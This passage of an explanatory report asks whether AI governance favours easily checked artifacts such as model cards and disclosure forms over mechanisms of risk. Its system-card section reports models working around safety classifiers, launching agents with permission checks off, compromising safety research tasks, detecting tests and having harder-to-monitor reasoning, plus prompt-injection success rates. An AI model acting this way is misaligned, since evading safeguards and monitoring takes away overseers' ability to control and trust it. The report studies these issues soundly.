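# Do AI governance efforts drift toward measurable artifacts and away from the mechanisms of risk?

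## What the question means and how it can be tested

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements meant to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, date from 2023 or later. The instruments include model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models, including tests and limits), disclosure forms, signed commitments, summit declarations and numeric thresholds, such as an amount of computing power above which a developer has extra duties. An outsider can check most of these quickly, for example by seeing whether a model card is online or whether a company has signed a commitment.

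Critics argue that what is easy to check has shaped AI governance more than what is dangerous. They say governments ask for what they can verify and companies supply it, while the events that would lead to harm continue much as before. Defenders answer that a duty has little force if nobody can check whether it is met, and that people who have to write something down often have to find it out first. The dispute is partly about facts, but "drift" can also mean several different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

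### Artifacts and mechanisms of risk

Many restaurant kitchens keep a sheet on the refrigerator door where staff write the temperature and their initials every few hours. The sheet is an artifact, meaning a document, score, threshold or signature whose existence anyone can check without examining the activity it describes. The mechanism of risk is the chain of causes that ends in harm. Here the compressor fails, the food warms, bacteria multiply, a cook serves the food and customers fall ill. An inspector who sees a full column of initials knows that somebody filled in the sheet, but not that the food is cold, because a tired cook may have written the same number six times at the end of a shift.

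The sheet can still help, because a cook who actually reads the thermometer will notice a failing refrigerator hours before anyone smells spoiled food. Whether the artifact acts on the mechanism of risk therefore depends on what people do to produce it, and a reader cannot tell this from the finished sheet.

The mechanism of risk is the chain of causes by which building or using an AI system leads to harm. Two measures describe any governance instrument. Coverage is how many steps of that chain the instrument acts on, and how strongly. Administrability is how easily an overseer can tell whether a company has met its duty. The charge of drift means that governance efforts have been gaining administrability at the expense of coverage.

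A six-step chain fits a wide range of AI cases. Each step is followed by an example about a hypothetical model that is good at breaking into computers.

1. A model gains a dangerous ability or tendency. In training it becomes able to find and exploit flaws in other people's software.
2. The developer detects this or does not. Its tests reveal the ability, or they are too easy, or nobody runs them.
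3. Someone, or the model itself, gains the means to act. A criminal opens an account or steals a copy, or the developer connects the model to the internet.
4. Safeguards hold or fail. The model refuses the request, a monitoring system flags the account, a network barrier stops the traffic, or none of this works.
5. Harm occurs. A hospital loses its patient records.
6. Someone responds. The developer cuts off access, the hospital restores its backups, an authority investigates.

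The first four steps can take place inside the company before public release, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late for them. Publication duties work only through readers, so their coverage depends on whether someone with the power to act, such as a customer who can go elsewhere or an official who can order a change, reads the published document and acts on it.

Administrability has four levels, according to what the overseer needs.

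| The overseer needs | What this can settle | In the kitchen | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web link | Whether the document exists | A sheet hangs on the door | The company has published a safety policy |
| A reading | Whether the document contains what the rule asks for | Every row has a temperature and initials | The model card reports the tests that the rule lists |
| Company records | Whether the document agrees with what the company recorded at the time | The refrigerator's electronic log matches the sheet | Internal test logs match the published results |
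| Access to premises and staff | Whether people do the work, including what no record holds | The inspector puts a probe in the food and talks to the cooks | An outside evaluator runs tests and interviews engineers |

Administrability falls from the top of the table to the bottom, but coverage does not necessarily rise. An inspector who can go anywhere in a building can still spend the day on trivial matters, and a number that anyone can look up might trigger a strict ban. If administrability and coverage always traded off against each other, there would be little to investigate.

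### Three claims of drift

*Choice* is the claim that governments pick instruments because they are easy to check, and pass over others that would act on more of the chain. A long list of documentation requirements does not establish this, because legislators may have chosen them after industry blocked anything stronger, or because no reliable test existed to require. Strong evidence would be a drafting history showing that lawmakers considered a stronger provision and dropped it because it was hard to administer. Laws that let officials demand records or send in inspectors count against the claim, especially if they become more common over time. So does a disclosure law that later becomes the basis for inspection.

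*Weakening* occurs when a commitment stays in place but its content softens from one version to the next. For example, "will" becomes "may", a danger threshold rises, or a promised safeguard disappears. Someone who checks only that the document exists would miss this, but comparing versions can establish it. AI companies publish and revise safety frameworks (their policies for testing for severe risks and acting on the results), so those versions can be compared. Revisions that add tests or bring in outside reviewers would count against weakening. The comparison still requires some judgement, because a company may drop a promise after learning that it was pointless, which doesn't weaken the commitment in any way that matters.

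*Diversion* is the claim that companies shift effort from controlling hazards to documenting them. It is the most serious of the claims and the hardest to test. A company can hire ten people to write reports without losing any safety engineers, so growth in paperwork doesn't prove diversion. A test has to compare how well the company controls hazards with how well it would have controlled them without the paperwork. Field studies of audits and inspections in other industries have come closest to making this comparison. Staff hours and budgets are useful evidence, but accident rates before and after a new paperwork requirement are better. If accidents fall after a requirement takes effect, and fall more than at similar firms without it, the claim is wrong for that requirement.

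The claims are independent. A legislature might choose a reporting duty only because it is convenient, and the duty might still make companies safer.

### Why drift might be expected

The shortest argument for expecting drift is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a paper about language models that make financial decisions, gives the usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper applies the law to a model that must comply with a policy and also interprets what compliance means. Regulatory language and tidy formatting accompany sound decisions under normal conditions, but not under stress. Similarly, where nobody inspects kitchens' temperature sheets, a full sheet is a good sign, because only careful kitchens fill them in. Once the city fines kitchens for gaps, every kitchen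 has a full sheet, so a full sheet no longer shows that a kitchen is careful. Goodhart's law does not give the size of the effect, but a measure that is hard to fake should remain more reliable than one that can be faked with a pen.

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that those demands did not fit well with what audits can do. Audits also impose their own values on the organisations being audited, often with unintended and harmful results. One of Power's examples is value-for-money auditing, in which auditors ask whether a public body has spent its money well. According to a case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, these audits were supposed to focus on outcomes and the effectiveness of policy, but in practice tended to focus on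 measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. Organisations meanwhile restructured themselves to be easy to audit. Critics now allege something similar about AI, though one difference is that the auditors Power described had access to the organisations they audited.

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily work "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Having the right structure brings legitimacy and money, but the structure often fits the work badly, and close inspection would reveal this. Organisations therefore keep the structure, let daily work depart from it and make inspection ceremonial. They also replace testable goals with categories they can't fail to meet. "Hospitals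 treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan write, and schools produce students rather than learning.

This happens more in some organisations than in others. Meyer and Rowan describe a range from producers whose output buyers can easily judge to schools, research units and government offices, whose output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but nobody can inspect a school-leaver in that way. The safety of an AI model seems to belong nearer the schools' end, since a year without a disaster may reflect good safeguards or good luck. Meyer and Rowan also deny that decoupling is fraud. People committed to a ceremonial structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, so a gap between policy and practice does not by itself prove danger.

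A company can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's goal, like a cook who reads the thermometer honestly every four hours in a kitchen where the real hazard is undercooked chicken. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it has become more common and more consequential than the older gap between policy and practice. They expect it where people must monitor and evaluate activities whose link to the goal is unclear. They say it leads to increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform and, often, the diversion of resources from core goals. This affects the choice of evidence, because an auditor who confirms that a company did everything its policy required has ruled out only the gap between policy and practice.

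Liability may add to this drift. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that better governance inside a company produces more detailed evidence, which a regulator can use against the company. This gives the company a reason to limit what it learns about hazards, regardless of how it handles its paperwork.

### The charge against AI governance, and a reply

The most sweeping recent version of the charge is that regulation can leave organisations with less control over AI than they had before. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes formal governance (committees, policies, reporting systems) from control, an organisation's actual ability to change or stop an AI system. Decoupling theory describes a gap between the two, while Frimpong proposes that growth in formal governance erodes control. In this account, new rules spread decisions across compliance,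 legal, ethics and audit departments until nobody clearly holds a veto. Organisations also set up bodies that can advise but not decide, and they rely on outside vendors whose models they cannot examine. When a system goes wrong, layers of approval slow the response.

Frimpong offers this as a theory for others to test, presents no data, and does not argue against regulation. The paper lists signs researchers could look for, including advisory posts without enforcement power, unclear veto rights and delayed decisions to intervene. An organisation may have had no clear veto before the regulation either, so a researcher would have to compare the same organisation before and after it. The hypothesis best suits the organisations Frimpong has in mind, which are banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies that often buy their AI from someone else. The argument about vendors is much weaker for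 a frontier developer, which owns its models.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a narrower criticism, aimed at disclosure. Rost rated six governance arrangements on six qualities drawn from political theory, such as accountability and the ability to correct or halt a system, and ordered them by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and that judges in some American courts see before sentencing, is at the low end. Its method is secret only because its maker claims a trade secret, and since the program does barely better than untrained volunteers, a reviewer who saw the method could understand it. Requiring disclosure would therefore solve most of the problem. Frontier models are at the high end, and some of them detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.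 Rost argues that even full access to such a model's internal parameters and training logs does not restore oversight. A published test score could accurately report how a model did on the test and still be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

The ratings are one person's, and Rost acknowledges a larger weakness. The arrangements for the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions behind them, so six cases cannot show whether capability or weak design is to blame. Rost calls the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI medical devices "strong", which counts against a simple reading of the charge because the FDA works largely through documents. These include evidence that manufacturers submit before sale, public summaries of decisions and a database of adverse events. But the FDA can also order a recall or take a device off the market, which makes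 its documents different from those that are only published on a website.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) likewise warns regulators not to mistake "regulatory artefacts" for an understanding of the system. Paz suggests that the companies best at compliance may also be best at managing appearances, but accepts that documentation and audits can improve transparency and accountability.

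The reply to these criticisms is that courts and inspectors can enforce measurable requirements more easily. Under a general duty to make AI safe, a company has little notice of what it must do, and a judge has little to decide until somebody has been hurt. Two honest inspectors could also disagree about whether the company had met the duty. A duty to run a named test and keep the results avoids these problems.

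*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) gives the best support for this reply and also shows its main drawback. It examines voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on certified fish and timber. Outsiders struggle to see what producers do, to connect practices with results, and to measure those results. If the rules are vague, producers can take the label and change nothing, so the designers of standards write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to make producers comply. Yet uniform rules cope badly with local differences and tangled causes, and they leave producers little room to use their own judgement. A standard that gets producers to follow its rules can therefore make those rules less effective at achieving its goals. Research on the results of such standards reflects this difficulty. Some studies Wijen cites found benefits, some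 found modest benefits, and others found none or a negative relation. Wijen thinks designers can't remove the trade-off but can reduce it, for instance by encouraging producers to adopt the goal as their own or by writing special rules for special settings.

Some of the complaint against artifacts may also be about using them for the wrong purpose. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns duties under the European Union's AI Act into automated checks, observes that the creators of model cards and similar documents meant them to communicate, not to decide whether a system may go into use. Lawmakers who want a test that systems must pass before use have to write one. To check for biased text, the paper gives a system sets of prompts that differ in a chosen respect and measures how its answers change. This measure is a proxy and so is open to Goodhart's law, but it does examine the system's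 behaviour. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks for use in audits, goes further and calls missing process the main cause of failure in real incidents. It says systems discriminate because nobody had to check them for fairness before deployment. The taxonomy bases this on audit experience and gives no count of incidents, but if it is right, the lack of an artifact is sometimes itself a source of risk.

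Power has moved some way towards this position. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) still holds that audit trails spread on their own, as the people who produce them learn to treat them as the facts. But Power now also argues that an audit trail can make a value visible and workable inside an organisation, whereas a value that nobody records can easily remain just words. The familiar harms of auditing then have to be weighed against this benefit.

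### A model that permits either result

Economists have a formal way to ask when rewarding paperwork draws effort away from safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who decides how much effort to give each of several tasks. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills in the tests, but they might neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests do not measure.

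Let $t_1$ be effort on the measurable task, $t_2$ effort on the task that nobody can measure, and $C(t_1,t_2)$ the agent's private cost. When the agent gives some effort to both, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. The denominator accounts for risk, where $r$ is the agent's aversion to it and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how steeply the cost of each task climbs. The crucial term is $C_{12}$, the effect of effort on one task on the cost of a little more effort on the other. The best reward is smaller when $C_{12}$ is positive, because the tasks compete, and it can even be negative for a task the principal values. It is larger when $C_{12}$ is negative, because the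 tasks help each other.

An example with invented numbers applies this to a regulated firm. Let $e_1$ be documentation and $e_2$ hazard control. Without a regulator, the firm gains 2 per unit of hazard control, because accidents are expensive. A regulator, who can see the documentation but not the hazard control, then adds a reward of 3 per unit of documentation (avoiding a fine of 3 would have the same effect).

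Suppose the cost is $\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2$, so that only total effort matters and time spent on one task is taken from the other. Before the reward, the firm puts all its effort into hazard control and stops at 2 units, beyond which more effort would cost more than it returns. After the reward, each unit of effort returns 3 on documentation and still returns 2 on control, so the firm moves all its effort to documentation and stops at 3 units. Its total effort rises by half, while its effort on hazard control falls from 2 units to 0.

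Now suppose the costs are separate, $\tfrac12e_1^2+\tfrac12e_2^2$, as they might be if different people did the two jobs. The firm produces 3 units of documentation and keeps control at 2.

Finally, suppose documentation lowers the cost of control, so that the firm's total cost is $\tfrac12e_1^2+\tfrac12e_2^2-\tfrac12e_1e_2$. The firm's best choices satisfy $e_2=2+\tfrac12e_1$ and $e_1=R+\tfrac12e_2$, where $R$ is the reward. Control rises from about 2.7 when $R=0$ to about 4.7 when $R=3$.

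| Cost to the firm | Documentation, before and after | Hazard control, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^2$ | 0 → 3 | 2 → 0 |
| $\tfrac12e_1^2+\tfrac12e_2^2$ | 0 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| $\tfrac12e_1^2+\tfrac12e_2^2-\tfrac12e_1e_2$ | 1.3 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 4.7 |

The collapse to zero depends on the extreme assumption that the tasks are perfect substitutes. With a milder conflict, a cost of $\tfrac12e_1^2+\tfrac12e_2^2+\tfrac12e_1e_2$, control falls from 2 to about 0.7. The sign of the last term determines whether control falls or rises, and the theory permits either. Under the general formula, the best reward for a document that is worthless in itself ($B_1 = 0$) is still positive if writing it makes control easier.

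Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a homeowner should not pay a builder a bonus for finishing on time if courtesy and attention to detail matter a great deal and no contract can measure them. They think commercial buyers do pay such bonuses because those buyers can specify and monitor quality. A regulator can do the equivalent by getting better at observing hazard control, which usually means moving down the table of administrability towards records and access. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company that hands its regulatory paperwork to a separate team follows that advice and protects its engineers' time, but the engineers probably lose the chance to discover something while writing.

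The model addresses only diversion. It assumes that the principal sets rewards wisely, so it cannot explain why a real government might choose badly. It also assumes that hazard control works if the firm does enough of it, which Bromley and Powell doubt. Within those limits, it shows that we should look at what people must do to produce the document. A cook who fills in the sheet from the office is using time that could have gone to the refrigerator, while one who has to read the thermometer first has already done part of the work of control. Similarly, an AI developer can write up a model's dangers from last year's text or from this month's tests, and a reader with only a web link may be unable to tell which.

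## Model cards and system cards

The model card began as a one- or two-page document that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Employers, hospitals and police forces were already using trained models, but the people choosing a model had no way to learn in advance where it would fail, so the failures came out afterwards. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

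The proposed card has nine sections: the model's basic details, its intended use, factors that might change its performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), the measures of performance, the evaluation data, the training data, the results for each group of people, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under intended use, the developer also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea that came from warning labels on food and toys. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles, Mitchell and colleagues warn against using it to judge emotion, because people labelled the pictures by appearance alone. This kind of warning acts on one step of the causal chain, the point at which somebody uses the model.

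Mitchell and colleagues did not expect a model card to do much by itself. They wrote that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well. They also wanted an updated card with every release, because they expected cards to go out of date. Their second sample card covers a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did better.

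### What developers filled in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face, a popular public library of AI models, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords to see which sections the developer had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
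|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can miss limitations described in unusual words, but the gap between the first row and the rest is too wide for that to explain. Developers can copy training settings from the code, but they have to investigate a model's limitations before they can describe them. Hugging Face's user study had already found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. Only 8.1% of the sections that described uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable settings, the problem that model cards were meant to solve.

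The environmental sections are unusual because model-building tools wrote 542 of the 639 automatically, using carbon emissions data that the tools themselves tracked. The developers of those models could measure and report emissions with almost no effort.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card changes how people treat a model. One of them wrote detailed cards, in about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models. In a batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger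 batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. Downloads also measure popularity, and a card that worked as the inventors of model cards hoped would sometimes reduce them by turning away people who had the wrong use in mind.

Model cards in a smaller, newer sample appear more complete in some areas. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that, of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% named out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The samples and methods differ too much to establish a trend.

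### A system card from September 2026

Unlike a smile detector, which has one job, a general-purpose model has thousands, and its risks depend partly on the filters, monitoring and access rules around it. Developers of frontier models therefore moved to the system card, which describes the whole product. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a card for the model alone would miss how they differ. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted people and organisations, while anyone can use Fable.

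| Part of the card | Pages | Steps of the chain it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Detection (who ran the tests) |
| Tests for catastrophic risk | 31 | Dangerous abilities, detection |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Dangerous abilities, safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Safeguards |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Means to act, safeguards |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Dangerous tendencies, detection, safeguards in internal use |
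| Model welfare | 27 | None (it concerns the model's own possible interests) |
| Capabilities | 40 | Abilities, mostly ordinary useful ones |

The card gives the most detail on what the model can do and how Anthropic tested this. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Experts in chemical and biological defence also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how much it contributed. They found that it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave doses that proved to be guesses. Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and applied safeguards to match. It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new one. Writing these pages required new tests, which are part of hazard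 control, though Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself.

Several results on safeguards are unfavourable. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) and, very rarely, launching other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own.

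The card has no section devoted to harm or response, the last two steps of the chain. It lists "rapid-response options" among protections against biological misuse. Anthropic discusses its safeguards at more length in a periodic risk report, which covers all its models and follows a separate schedule. The latest report when the card was published had come out in August and described the situation as of 15 July.

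### Late and missing cards

Developers sometimes release a model before its card or without one, so early users lack the information a card would give them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March 2026, but GPT-5.4 Pro, a version of the same model, had no card of its own. For the next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Pro version is the same underlying model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, so safety results for the ordinary version are "strong proxies" for it.

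Some of these explanations are better than others. Calling a release experimental does nothing to protect the people who use it. A model may well need less documentation if the company shows that it is weaker than one it has already documented. Pointing out that two versions share an underlying model is reasonable for many tests, but extra computation can make a model more capable, and OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where it judges that the extra computation could change the risks.

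Cards can also come early. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when the US government had asked it to limit the model to a small group of partners, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. Late cards may become rarer now that California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

### Before release and after it

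The main criticism of cards, which applies even to those published on time, is that they describe a model at one moment, while the risk changes as the company uses the model internally, alters its safeguards and connects it to new tools. *Governance-as-Code* gives a hypothetical example in which a card lists a model's hallucination rate as 3% and isn't updated when the rate in real use rises to 9%.

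A risk rating in one of Anthropic's system cards also went out of date within weeks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic said it had assessed the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) as very low. In the September card, it put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

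Companies usually publish no card before release, though they may already be using the model internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and on 9 September OpenAI added an explanation of how one of its alignment tests related to that incident. It also warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Anthropic's September card reports on internal use, but readers learned of that use only once the model was on sale. For testing and internal use before release, then, a card mostly records what has already happened and does little to prevent harm.

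### What outsiders have done with bad news

Defenders of system cards can point out that companies publish unflattering material in them and that people use it. The clearest case is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had limited Fable's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic originally wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Two days later it revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to one of its Opus models. Users could hardly have detected the original safeguards on their own, since a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that publication prompted the change.

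*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the same card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula highlighted a test result reported in the card: the British government's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula criticized Anthropic for placing this and other declines beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on private test methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public.

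Others have used the numbers for their own purposes. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards, to compare models released between April 2024 and July 2025. They found that attacks had become less successful but that an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. A day after the GPT-6 Astra card appeared, Patience (2026) cited it in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's note on the release, and reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor for signs of misalignment.

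These cases are decent evidence that people read the cards, including the parts that reflect badly on the company. The evidence that reading them leads to safer products is much weaker, and of these cases, only the hidden safeguard suggests that it does.

### What a reader can check

An overseer with a web link can check whether a card exists and whether it came out before the model. An overseer who reads the card can see which tests the company reports, who ran them, which version of the model they used and whether the results fit the company's conclusions. Comparing successive cards lets the overseer find declines and abandoned tests. For example, Anthropic announced in September that it plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades the screening used by companies that make DNA to order, because it doubts that the results mean much in practice.

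When Anthropic updated a test of virology knowledge, the ranking of two of its models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic regards the differences as unimportant, and they probably are, but an overseer whose rule relied on these scores would have ranked the models differently depending on which version of the test the rule used.

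Outside readers cannot detect some errors in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that, of the questions in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, the company had trained the model only on the public training set. Anthropic later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test questions, although the reported scores came from a separate private set. Readers of the original statement had no way to catch the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview needed corrections the day after publication, including one to an outside evaluator's findings and another to a quotation that came from a different model. Anthropic deserves credit for logging these mistakes.

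The same limit affects decisions about risk. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for automated research, giving as one reason that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the decision on 5.2. He cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is so close to the threshold that whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on how one measures the pace of research inside the company, and readers of the card cannot measure that themselves.

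## Disclosure forms and transparency scores

Apart from a few recent legal requirements, developers decide what to put in a model card. A disclosure form fixes the questions in advance, so readers can see which ones a developer left unanswered. The European Union has two such forms for AI models, and California has a similar law. Most of their questions concern training data.

| | Who receives it | Who checks it | Harms in view |
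|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The public | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act | Copyright infringement, misuse of personal data, bias in products built on the model |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Companies that build on the model, and regulators on request | The AI Office | Unsafe downstream use |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | No designated body | Copyright infringement, misuse of personal data |

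### The EU summary of training content

Under the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's fields. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce rights they already have.

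| Field | What the developer must give | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name, release date, languages, date of the latest data, and size within one of three bands | Companies judging whether the data is diverse enough |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest | Copyright holders, researchers |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Few people, since the rights holders already know |
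| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Copyright holders, people whose data is included |
| Scraped web data | Names and behaviour of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by volume | Copyright holders, people whose data is included |
| User data | Whether training used people's prompts or data from the developer's other products | Users |
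| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | Competitors |
| Other sources | A description | Anyone checking for gaps |
| Processing | How the developer respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content | Copyright holders, regulators |

Much of this is deliberately coarse. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one model in that band could have been trained on almost ten thousand times as much text as another. The list of domains is probably the most useful field for a copyright holder, but a photographer's small personal website is unlikely to be in the top 10%. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell such people on request whether they scraped a particular site.

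The Commission attributes the lack of detail to trade secrets and to the Act's wording, which calls for a summary. Critics allege a different motive, that governments pick whatever is easy to check. The way compliance is checked fits that claim better than the lack of detail does. The AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

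The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out that OpenAI and Google at first put only short descriptions of their data in model cards. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) suggested that companies were exploiting the delay. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

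The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the January search, had counted 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including at least one from each of those six developers. Some of the growth reflects new models and longer searching, and the approach of enforcement may also have helped. Maynard, who kept a separate count on a personal website, had found summaries from Google, Meta and OpenAI by mid-2026 but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, which had all published some by 7 August. The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it could find none.

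The summaries' contents are less impressive. By August the lab had found no developer that listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so readers could not look up which pages it held. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for its Grok model mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material. An official can spot a missing list of websites by opening the document, so difficulty of checking does not explain the omission.

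In December, every summary from OpenAI and Anthropic that the lab had graded received a D+ for usefulness. The seven summaries that received an A+ came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, all much smaller developers. To grade a summary, an evaluator marks up to 242 details as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. "Usefulness" means that readers can find and understand the information, and a high grade doesn't show that any copyright holder has used it. Simple training data also makes a high grade easier to get. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed material, about which the template requires very little.

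### The Model Documentation Form

The AI Act also requires developers to document their models for regulators and for downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own products. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this. Signing the code is optional, but developers that do not sign must still produce the documentation another way. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

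The form has eight parts:

- general information, including the developer's name, the model's name and evidence that a copy of the model is authentic
- the model's properties, such as its architecture and size
- how the developer distributes and licenses it
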